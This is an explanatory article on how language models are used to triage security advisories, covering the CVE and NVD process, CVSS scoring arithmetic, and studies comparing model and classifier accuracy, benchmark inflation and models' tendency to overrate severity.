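# Language models that triage security advisories

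## What is a security advisory, and why are language models used to triage them?

A security advisory is a published notice that a product has a flaw, with a list of what the flaw affects and instructions for dealing with it. Software vendors, open-source maintainers, security firms and government agencies all issue them. A hospital or a bank may run software from hundreds of suppliers, so somebody there has to work out which notices are real, which apply to products the organisation has, how serious each flaw is and how soon it needs fixing. Security teams call this triage. Many of them now give part of it to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, mainly because there is too much for people to read. The main public list of flaws grew by about 100,000 entries in the first ten and a half months of 2026, roughly double the number added in all of 2025.

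### From a finder's report to a CVE record

On 3 December 2025, the maintainers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, published an advisory about a critical flaw in React Server Components, the part of the toolkit that runs on the server. The flaw let attackers run their own code on someone else's server. The advisory followed a typical path, though more quickly than most.

The person who finds a flaw like this may be an independent researcher, a customer, a member of the vendor's staff or, increasingly, someone running an AI tool over the code. The finder usually reports it to the vendor privately, so that it can be fixed before attackers learn of it. But since 26 October 2026, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). More than 90% of the reports curl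 had received in recent years were below High severity, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, hopes more people will help rate and fix these less severe flaws publicly.

Next, someone requests an identifier from the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Since 1999, the programme has given each listed flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The React flaw is CVE-2025-55182. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the list, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. Government funding nearly lapsed in 2025 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). MITRE shares the job of assigning identifiers with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), an international group of vendors and researchers.

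*CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes what happens next. The CNA uses a decision tree to decide whether the flaw belongs on the list, and counting rules to decide whether it needs one identifier or several. The finder writes a description or fills in a template. The description must name the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The likely impact, the route of attack and the state of the fix are optional. The CNA can hold an identifier as "reserved" while details are missing, or reject the request. A vendor that thinks the flaw is not real can challenge it, and the record then carries a "disputed" tag.

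Only the CNA has checked the resulting CVE record at this point, and the CNA is sometimes the vendor of the affected product. A CVE identifier also doesn't prove that a flaw is dangerous. The Linux kernel team, which works on the core of the Linux operating system, assigns CVEs on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", knowing that some will turn out to be harmless. jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) ranks that team third in the world by number of CVEs published in 2025. In a September 2026 framework, CISA acknowledged that the quality of CVE records is uneven. It proposed measuring the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correcting, but set no targets or deadlines, according to Mascellino's *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026).

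### Enrichment

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by adding the details other software needs to act on it. They go through the record's references and search the web for more. They assign a weakness type and, if nobody else has done so, a severity score. Then they list the affected products and versions in machine-readable form. A second experienced team member checks the result before it goes out. The analysts work only from public information, so a vendor scoring its own product may know things they don't.

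The analysts are contractors, and most of the work is manual. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) estimates that scoring severity and listing affected products take up 80% of enrichment time, and that listing products takes longer than scoring. CISA has run its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, since May 2024. It stopped producing product lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long, and the NVD has been the only US government source for them since.

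Six schemes come up constantly in this work, and each answers a different question.

| Scheme | Question it answers | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | What type of weakness is it? | The CNA, CISA or an NVD analyst |
| CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) | Which products and versions have it? | Mostly NVD analysts; some vendors try |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How severe is it? | Usually the CNA; otherwise CISA or an NVD analyst |
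| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue) | Have attackers already used it? | CISA |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | How likely is exploitation in the next 30 days? | A statistical model run by FIRST, an association of incident response teams |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | What should the organisation do about it? | CISA for the technical answers; each organisation for its own mission |

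In CVSS version 3.1, the scorer picks a value for each of eight base metrics. Four describe the attack: the attack vector (for example, over a network or only with physical access to the machine), the attack complexity, the privileges an attacker needs beforehand, and user interaction, meaning whether a victim has to do something such as click a link. The fifth, scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The other three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker can read data, change it or knock the system out. The string of chosen values is called the vector, and a fixed formula turns it into a score from 0 to 10. The severity levels are None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above).

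A small scoring choice can change a flaw's severity level. A flaw scores 9.8, which is Critical, if anyone on the internet can exploit it easily, with no password and no help from a victim, and it does the maximum damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability without spreading to other components. If a victim has to click a link first, the score drops to 8.8, which is High.

People often disagree about these values. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General drew 72 flaws at random and had two of its cybersecurity specialists score each one independently. Of the 69 they could analyse, the two gave the same vector for 8, or 12%. This figure overstates their disagreement, because two vectors count as different even if only one of their eight values differs, which may barely change the score. NIST also pointed out that its own analysts train for several months and double-check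 every score. Even so, published scores are an imperfect standard for testing a model, because they are themselves somebody's judgement. The inspector general's staff also tried an AI model, which they did not name, and found about the same inconsistency.

A CVSS base score doesn't show whether anyone is attacking a flaw. CISA's KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA added the React flaw on 5 December 2025, two days after the advisory, with a deadline of 12 December, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)*. EPSS uses data on past exploitation to estimate the chance of an attack in the coming month. SSVC is a decision tree rather than a score. Its questions cover whether attackers are using the flaw, how much damage they could do and how far the organisation's mission depends on the affected system. Each branch ends in an action, from monitoring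 the flaw to fixing it at once.

### The alert and the decision to patch

Organisations often learn of a vulnerability through an alert from a scanner, a program that lists the software on each machine and compares it with the known affected versions. Many scanners get those versions from the CPE statements in the NVD, and a scanner that depends on them can't match a vulnerability whose statement is missing. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* makes this point. Tenable sells scanners and has an interest in the matter, but the point follows from how the matching works. An alert shows that a vulnerable version is installed, but not whether an attacker could reach the flawed code.

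Someone then has to decide whether to patch now, switch off the affected feature, take the machine offline or wait for the next planned update. Patches sometimes break things, so waiting can be sensible. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced a mix of older rules for US federal agencies with a directive that sets patching deadlines based on four facts: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Depending on the combination, the agency has 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Deadlines for KEV flaws had mostly been 14 to 21 days. In the worst cases, the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch was installed.

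Three of those four facts are the same for every organisation, and a good advisory or a public catalogue will supply them. Only the organisation knows the fourth, which is whether its machine can be reached from the internet. Once it decides to patch, an administrator tests the patch, installs it and runs the scanner again to confirm that the alert has gone.

### What a language model does with an advisory

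A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given an advisory and an instruction such as "write the CVSS vector for this flaw", it generates an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. The answer can draw on the wording of the advisory, on patterns from training, which may include thousands of older advisories and their published scores, and on material fetched by the surrounding software, such as the KEV catalogue or a list of the organisation's machines. Without the fetched material, the model has no information about whether an exploit appeared yesterday or whether the organisation owns the product. The model can also produce a wrong vector that looks as well-formed as a correct one.

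Advisories are written in prose, and every vendor writes them differently, but scanners and ticketing systems need structured fields. Much of NVD analysts' manual work is converting advisories into those fields, and language models are appealing because they can attempt the conversion in seconds.

Teams use models for four main parts of triage. The first is scoring, where the model picks the CVSS values or severity level, and testers can compare its choices with published ones. The second is summarising long advisories and extracting details such as the affected versions, the weakness type or the fix. One wrong version number can leave a machine unpatched. The third is ranking flaws by urgency, which depends heavily on local facts that no advisory contains. The fourth is checking whether the flaw exists at all. The text alone is not always enough to determine this, because a well-written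 false report may contain no sign that it is false.

A mistake in any of these can lead the model to underrate or overrate a flaw. If the model underrates a flaw, it may stay unfixed until an attacker finds it. Overrating flaws wastes staff time, and if it happens often enough, people stop paying attention to the ratings.

### More records than analysts can handle

NIST used to enrich nearly every record. In February 2024 its enrichment contract lapsed and the work nearly stopped. A new contract followed in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November. NIST publicly said it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculates that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, when NIST had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024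 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

NIST and the inspector general emphasise different causes of the backlog. NIST (2026) stresses the growth in submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were almost a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The inspector general puts more of the blame on management. NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and at least 21,000 pieces of its enrichment work duplicated CISA's. Both accounts can be true, because the lapse created the backlog and rising volume would have made it very hard to clear even for a well-run programme.

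On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. It now gives priority to three categories:

- flaws in the KEV catalogue
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems and the systems that manage logins, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026)

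All other records still appear in the database, but with the lowest priority and no scheduled date for enrichment. NIST moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into the same category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will do so "as resources allow".

The guide sets a target of one business day for KEV flaws. None of these flaws are in the backlog, and the NIST announcement describes them as always having had priority. Some were still handled slowly. When the inspector general checked 226 flaws that had entered KEV between February 2024 and December 2025, 34% had waited longer than one weekday.

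The new policy came just before the steepest growth so far. In February, FIRST forecast about 60,000 CVEs for 2026, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported. By June the forecast was 66,000. The count passed that figure by mid-September, when CISA cited a projection of 96,000 for the full year. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 100,222 as of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to Cornelißen. On either count, NIST would cover less than half of the year's new entries even if it repeated its record output of 2025.

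AI is a large part of the reason advisories have increased. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people searching for flaws with AI tools. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Cisco's security research unit showing that Microsoft's monthly releases averaged about 100 advisories before June 2026. October's release had 1,415, and attackers had exploited one of them.

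Exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure. The same unit found that published CVEs rose 105% in a year while additions to KEV rose 37%, and VulnCheck estimates that attackers consistently use about 1.4% of flaws. Most of the new entries will never be exploited, but a team still has to work out which ones will, and it has less time to do it. According to VulnCheck, the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

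*NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST is developing its own automated systems and in August asked the public how to rebuild the database for an age of AI research. Meanwhile, the teams that use the data have to do the work that NIST has dropped. Nearly 80% of CVE programme participants were supplying severity scores by August 2025, but NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when a CNA has provided one. For a flaw outside the three categories, a team may have little more than a short description and the CNA's score, if there is one.

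## How accurately do models score severity from a short description?

The description in a CVE record is often only a sentence or two. In a test published in March 2026, GPT-5 chose the right value for 79% of CVSS metrics from that text alone. Always choosing the most common value would have scored 57%. Under the scoring formula, errors in some metrics change the severity score more than errors in others.

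### From vector to score

CVSS gives each metric value a fixed weight. These are the version 3.1 weights for a flaw whose damage stays within the flawed component (Scope: Unchanged):

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
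| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine them in three steps:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the damage can spread to other components (Scope: Changed), Impact becomes 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)^15, where B is the part in square brackets above. The weights for Low and High privileges become 0.68 and 0.50, and the final sum is multiplied by 1.08. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

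Anyone can exploit the 9.8 flaw from the previous section remotely, without an account or a victim's help. Its vector starts with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for the attack and ends with S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H for the scope and the damage. The part in square brackets is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, which makes Impact 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8 (Critical).

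If Privileges Required changes from None to Low, meaning that the attacker needs an ordinary account first, exploitability falls to 2.835 and the sum to 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8 (High). If the attacker needs an administrator's account, the score is 7.2. A version of the original flaw that has no effect on availability scores 9.1, which is still Critical. For flaws like this one, misjudging the privileges distorts a team's priorities more than misjudging the effect on availability.

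### Six models on 31,000 CVEs

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs published from 2019 onwards and asked for the eight metric values. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained two worked examples, because two had worked better than none, five or ten in a trial on 6,000 CVEs. The researchers withheld the CVE identifiers so that the models could not use them to recall the published vectors. They marked the answers against the vectors in the CVE List, not the NVD's.

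The baseline in this table is the accuracy of always giving the commonest value.

| Metric | Baseline | GPT-5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 37.30% | 78.10% | 40.8 |
| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% | 30.7 |
| Availability | 39.65% | 67.95% | 28.3 |
| User Interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% | 25.7 |
| Privileges Required | 49.51% | 71.61% | 22.1 |
| Attack Vector | 72.65% | 87.96% | 15.3 |
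| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% | 8.8 |
| Attack Complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was 85% accurate on Attack Complexity, barely better than answering "Low" every time, since about 84% of the flaws have Low complexity. The other five models did worse than always answering "Low". GPT-5's 78% accuracy on Integrity was a much bigger improvement on guessing.

GPT-5 had the best accuracy on every metric except Attack Vector, where Gemini reached 89%. Across all eight metrics Gemini averaged 77%, GPT-4o and Grok-3 about 73%, and DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 66%. (The paper prints DeepSeek's average for Grok-3 as well, but Grok-3's eight results average 73%.)

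In many of their errors, models chose the most common value. They often answered Network for attack vector when the attacker needed local access, and None for user interaction when a victim had to do something. Both mistakes raise the score. For privileges required, models usually confused None with Low; in the worked example, None gives a score of 9.8 and Low gives 8.8.

The models also tended to make mistakes on the same CVEs. All six gave the wrong Availability value for 28.7% of CVEs, and GPT-5 was wrong for 32%. The true overlap may be smaller, because the paper's figures for Attack Complexity are inconsistent. The paper reports that all six models were wrong for 17.9% of CVEs, but that GPT-5, one of the six, was wrong for only 15.3%.

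Combining the models helped very little, as expected if they share most of their errors. The researchers trained a second layer of classifiers on the six models' answers and on how much the models agreed. On CVEs held back for testing, the best combination averaged 79.5%, against 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. Scope improved by 3 points, but six of the eight metrics improved by less than one point.

Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute much of this to the descriptions, which often omit the privileges an attacker needs or whether a victim has to act. They prompted GPT-4o to explain a small sample of its errors, and its answers listed missing details, ambiguous phrases and overgeneralising from similar flaws. This is weak evidence because a model's explanation of a mistake may have little to do with what caused it. In a separate trial on 1,000 CVEs, adding the weakness type and the list of affected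 products made almost no difference, and neither field would normally show whether the attacker needs an account.

### Prompted models and trained classifiers

The main alternative to prompting a general-purpose model is to train a classifier on tens of thousands of descriptions that people have already scored. Some classifiers use counts of words and phrases. Others use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

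*Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (Marchiori, Donadel and Conti, April 2025) compared prompting language models with feeding embeddings into XGBoost, a standard machine-learning classifier. The seven prompted models were mostly small and included GPT-4o mini and a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Gemma 3 had the highest average accuracy of the seven, at 74%, while the best embedding classifier averaged 81%.

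Gemma 3 was more accurate than the classifier on Attack Vector (95% against 89%), Attack Complexity (92% against 87%) and User Interaction (95% against 87%). It was much less accurate on Privileges Required (48% against 73%) and Availability (47% against 77%). Using Gemma 3 for the first three of these metrics and the classifier for the other five gave an accuracy of 83.5%.

The results are not directly comparable because the prompted models and the classifier were tested on different CVEs. The prompted models scored the 1,000 newest, from March 2025 onwards. The classifier was tested on a fifth of the whole collection, which runs from 2002 to 2025, so its training data may have included near-copies of the test cases.

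A trained classifier also needs labelled examples. In *AutoCVSS*, Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches with different amounts of data and found that language models were a useful complement where examples were scarce. They concluded that language models are the only viable approach when there are no examples, as when a new version of CVSS comes out. With plenty of data, the gap between language models and trained classifiers was small. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o with 24 examples in its prompt missed the published score by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.55 for the best trained classifier and 0.76 for a weaker one.

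Researchers disagree about how much a better prompt helps. Marchiori and colleagues tried adding three worked examples, adding a description of the weakness type, and requesting one metric at a time. None of these helped much, and some made the results worse. But Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59% to over 82% by adding expert rules for choosing each value. Under one rule, the model first checks whether an attacker can carry out the attack remotely, and if so, it chooses Network. The results may differ because a description of a weakness such as SQL injection gives the model more information about the flaw, while a scoring rule explains how to classify the flaw under CVSS.

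Some of those rules are hard to guess. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a website that runs in visitors' browsers. CVSS guidance treats the browser as a separate component, so Scope is always Changed. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on full bug reports, and the best prompted model got this right in only 11 of 72 cases. Adding similar examples to the prompt raised that to 59, and a trained classifier got all 72 right. So models can share an error because they haven't learned a convention, even when the text contains all the relevant facts.

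#### A small model trained for the job

Training a small language model on past scores can teach it these conventions. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li did this in October 2026 with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 40,000 CVEs from 2022 and 2023, which took two and a half hours on a single Apple M5 Pro chip. They then tested it on 36,325 CVEs from 2024, scoring its predictions against the NVD's vectors.

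The trained model got the severity level right for 69.9% of CVEs and the whole vector right for 48.8%. Its score was off by 0.85 points on average. A much simpler classifier, based on counts of words and two-word phrases, got 67.1% of severity levels and 44.1% of vectors right, and its score was off by 0.94 points. The researchers trained and tested that classifier and several similar ones in nine minutes. For a team with little computing power, the language model's gain of 2.8 percentage points in severity accuracy may not be worth the extra computation.

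The trained model got 88% of individual metrics right on average, but a single error makes the whole vector wrong. The model got exactly one metric wrong in a quarter of CVEs, and in 38% of those cases it was Privileges Required.

The tests behind this 88% and GPT-5's 79% used different flaws and different people's vectors. Their baselines also differ. Attack Complexity was Low for 94% of the 2024 flaws in the NVD, against 84% in the data used to test GPT-5. The higher score therefore doesn't show that a tiny trained model beats a large general one.

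The trained model overrated flaws much more often than it underrated them. It labelled 7,568 CVEs Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its Critical labels matched the NVD's. It gave 20% of flaws a score of 9.8, about twice the true share. It matched the NVD on 77% of the flaws the NVD rated Critical, but on only 11% of those rated Low. Dixit and colleagues advise checking any predicted 9.8 before moving the flaw to the front of the queue.

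Two of its errors show how a missing detail produces a 9.8:

- CVE-2024-0003 lets a "malicious user" create a privileged account through a "remote administrative service". NIST scored it 7.2, on the basis that the attacker needs high privileges. The model chose None for Privileges Required and got everything else right, which gave 9.8.
- CVE-2024-0008 concerns web sessions that fail to expire in a product from Palo Alto Networks. NIST scored it 8.8 because a victim has to do something, but the description doesn't mention a victim. The model chose None for User Interaction and again gave 9.8.

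The researchers consider both of the model's readings arguably reasonable. A person with only the same two sentences might well make the same choices.

The trained model was least accurate on very short descriptions. It got 62% of severity levels right in the shortest quarter (under 194 characters) and 74% in each of the two longest quarters. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between length and accuracy, but they looked for a straight-line relationship, and accuracy that rises at first and then levels off would show up only weakly. Extra words probably help until the description covers the basics.

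Without training, Phi-3.5 was close to useless at scoring severity. On a sample of 2,000 CVEs, it got 21% of severity levels right and called 62% of the flaws Critical, when the true share was 13%. The score it wrote matched its own vector in only 3.4% of cases. Computing the severity from the vector raised its accuracy to 43.5%, still below the 47.5% it would have got by always answering "Medium". Phi-3.5 is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do, but they show why a team should have ordinary software calculate the score from the vector.

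#### Scoring before the CVE record exists

Evidence about a flaw may be public in mailing lists, bug trackers and researchers' posts before a polished CVE description appears. A classifier that works well on finished descriptions does much worse on this early material. When Ma and colleagues applied a small classifier trained on NVD descriptions to early reports, its average error rose from 0.89 to 1.31 points.

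A system described in November 2026 first discards reports unrelated to security, then removes irrelevant sentences from the rest. GPT-4o mini scores Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and User Interaction, because the evidence for these is often scattered across several sentences. Small trained classifiers score Scope and the three impact metrics, which more often depend on keywords such as "crash" or "information disclosure".

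On 851 early reports held out for testing, the full system's scores were off by 0.72 points on average. GPT-4o mini alone was off by 1.31 points, and the same kind of small classifier, trained on early reports and used for all eight metrics, was off by 0.88. The early reports appeared an average of 38 days before the official scores.

Most of the gain over GPT-4o mini could therefore come from training a classifier on the right kind of text. Splitting the work improved the results further. The split resembles the combination that Marchiori and colleagues found best, except that they gave Privileges Required to the classifier. On finished descriptions, the system's error was 0.86, well above the 0.55 of the best trained classifier in AutoCVSS.

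### What can inflate a result

Uneven data is the easiest problem to spot. In the 2024 NVD data, a model can reach 94% accuracy on Attack Complexity by never answering "High". One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each value so that rare values count as much as common ones. Airey (2026) used this measure in a University of Otago thesis, *High Accuracy, Low Understanding*, and found weaknesses on rare values that the headline figures had hidden.

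Including a CVE identifier in the prompt can inflate a model's accuracy, because published vectors are widely available online and the model may have seen them in training. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added identifiers to the descriptions of 1,000 CVEs from 2024, accuracy rose sharply, which they attribute to the models recalling the published vectors. Tests that include identifiers are therefore a poor guide to how accurately a model would score a newly published flaw.

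Removing the CVE identifier doesn't fully prevent a model from recalling the score, because it may also have seen the description next to its CVSS vector during training. The researchers acknowledge they could not rule this out in their own test. Testing on flaws published after the model's training data ends is safer. Phi-3.5's training data reportedly ends in October 2023, before any of the 2024 CVEs used to test it.

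Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact duplicates. Vendors reuse sentences, so one description may differ from another only in the name of a product or a function. If researchers divide the records at random, some near-duplicates are split between the training and test sets, and a classifier can succeed by matching them.

The Phi-3.5 results suggest how much this might matter. On 1,000 random CVEs from the same two years as its training data, the model got 76% of severity levels and 64% of whole vectors right. On the following year's CVEs, it got 70% and 49%. Near-duplicates may not explain the whole drop, because products and scoring habits also change from year to year, and the researchers had used the first set to choose which version of the model to keep. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a security team, which always has to score new flaws with a model trained on past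 ones.

A model can also get the right answer for a poor reason. Airey studied classifiers from the same family as BERT, an older kind of language model, using several methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. Correct predictions often depended on indirect cues in the text rather than on evidence that would justify the CVSS value. For example, if most past flaws in a certain product needed no privileges, a classifier could learn to answer "None" whenever the product's name appears, and would be wrong about a flaw that did need them. Some descriptions contain little besides product names. The one for CVE-2024-0057 consists of the names of three Microsoft products followed by "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability".

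Inconsistent human scoring lowers the models' measured accuracy, because some reasonable answers count as errors. Airey also ran a user study and found that people were unsure about the same kind of underspecified text. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite earlier research in which 68% of participants changed their ratings when they scored the same flaws a second time. The US inspector general's two specialists chose the same vector for only 12% of flaws. Phi-3.5 scored 49%, but it had trained on tens of thousands of NVD vectors and was tested on how well it could reproduce more of them, so its higher score does not show that it is a better judge than the specialists.

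### The CTIBench severity task

Model developers often report a single figure for severity scoring, taken from CTIBench, a 2024 set of security tests. In its severity task, a model receives 1,000 CVE descriptions and must produce a CVSS v3.1 vector for each. The scoring software converts each vector to a base score and calculates the difference from the published score. The average of these differences is the mean absolute deviation, where lower is better.

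Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) divides the average deviation by 10 and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score is better. A score of 0.80 means that the model was off by 2 points on average, not that 80% of its answers were right. An error of that size would turn a 7.5 into a 9.5.

In the August 2025 results, GPT-4o mini scored 0.792 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.840. Cisco's own 8-billion-parameter security model scored 0.802, slightly below the 0.815 of the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored highest at 0.867, ahead of the 27-billion-parameter version at 0.821.

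These scores are less impressive than they look. A program that answered 7.0 for every flaw would be off by about 1.5 points on average and score about 0.85, assuming the mix of severity levels in the 2024 NVD data and scores spread evenly within each level. This is a rough estimate for a different set of CVEs, but a score of 0.85 would beat ten of the eleven models in Cisco's table. The program would still be no help in triage, because it would rank every flaw the same.

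Results from different laboratories may not be comparable either. The original CTIBench scoring leaves out answers that contain no valid vector, while Weerawardhena and colleagues count each one as an error of 10 points. Under their rule, if a model's valid answers were off by an average of 1.5 points but 5% of its answers had no valid vector, its score would drop from 0.85 to about 0.81.

A model's final answer can be hard to identify because the model may discuss one vector and settle on another, or add a comment after its answer. The released CTIBench software takes the last vector that appears anywhere in the response. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared this method with reading only the final line of the same stored responses. The two methods disagreed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one found a vector. The benchmark also gives no date for its reference scores,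 which the NVD sometimes revises.

Weerawardhena and colleagues searched several public training datasets for CTIBench questions. In Primus-Reasoning, whose creators built it partly from CTIBench tasks, they found between 73% and 83% of the questions in the severity task, depending on the search method. A model trained on that dataset could therefore score well from memory. They found no exact matches in Tülu 3 or Alpaca, two widely used general datasets.

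None of these studies tested a leading closed model released in 2026, and the strongest general-purpose model with detailed results is GPT-5, from 2025. Newer models may well apply the scoring conventions better and make fewer mistakes when the description contains the evidence. But if the description doesn't say whether the attacker needs an account, a stronger model would still have to guess unless it could open the full advisory or the original bug report.

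## Which way do models err when they read a full report?

Short CVE descriptions leave out details that scorers need, so Jafarikhah and colleagues recommended giving models richer material, such as the code that demonstrates an attack. The report that a finder sends to a vendor often contains that code. It also contains the finder's own view of how much harm the flaw could do, and bug bounty platforms usually pay finders more for severe flaws. In an October 2026 test on reports like these, prompted models got at most half of the severity levels right and overrated flaws far more often than they underrated them.

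### 240 reports from Huntr

For that test, *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) used 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. Huntr publishes each report with a CVSS vector that the vendor and the finder have agreed on, and the researchers treated that vector as the right answer. Under these vectors, 43 of the flaws were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one None.

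The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1, a large and a small version of Llama 3.1, and three other small open models. The researchers tried four prompts. In one they requested only a score, and in another they told the model to work out the vector first. The other two were the same but included one worked example. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, so the researchers gave it only two of the prompts, which made 30 combinations of model and prompt. They also fine-tuned (further trained) the four small models on about 4,000 other reports.

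| Method | Severity levels right |
|---|---|
| Always answering Medium | 39.17% |
| Word-count model trained to predict the severity level | 36.25% |
| Word-count model trained to predict the score | 42.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (small), best prompt | 43.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, best prompt | 45.42% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 49.58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best prompt | 49.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 56.25% |

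With only 240 reports, each figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the best prompted models may be little better than the word-count model trained to predict the score. The fine-tuned model's result is inflated because the researchers chose its training settings using the same 240 reports.

GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 5 points between prompts. Small models gained much more from a worked example, mainly because it got them to answer the question. Without the example, the small Llama refused to score 70 of the 240 reports, and Mistral-7B answered a different question 116 times.

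Every combination overrated at least 45.4% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91.0% of them. The share of reports underrated ranged from 7.2% to 47.9%, so at least one combination must have erred about equally in both directions, although Feng and colleagues found overrating far more common overall. In every combination, at least 14.6% of scores were off by more than 3 points, and the worst combination was off by two or more severity levels in 41.6% of cases.

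When the prompt included an example but didn't ask for the vector to be worked out, no model correctly labelled more than one of the 25 Low reports. Seven of the eight models called too many reports High, and the most extreme gave that label to 123 reports when only 77 were High. Feng and colleagues suggest this happens because one plausible route of attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score is right only if no worse route exists, which reports rarely establish.

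Models that tend to rate reports too high can still rate Critical ones too low. Qwen2.5-7B labelled only two reports Critical, so it missed at least 41 of the 43 Critical reports. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem on ordinary bug reports from Eclipse, an open-source programming tool. A fine-tuned Llama 3 missed 64% of the Critical reports and a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 missed 31%, and most misses were one level too low. A team therefore can't fix a model's scores by subtracting a point from all of them, because that would push some of the worst flaws further down the queue.

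### Three confusions

To find out why the scores were wrong, Feng and colleagues compared the models' explanations for four reports with the agreed vectors. Three were chosen at random, and the fourth was the only report with a severity of None. They identified three confusions.

#### Possible harm read as harm that happened

One report described a path traversal flaw that let an attacker overwrite files they should not have been able to reach. The finder added that an attacker could, for example, plant login keys or a hidden page for running commands. The agreed vector rates Confidentiality as None because the flaw itself discloses no data. Every model that gave a usable answer chose High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data.

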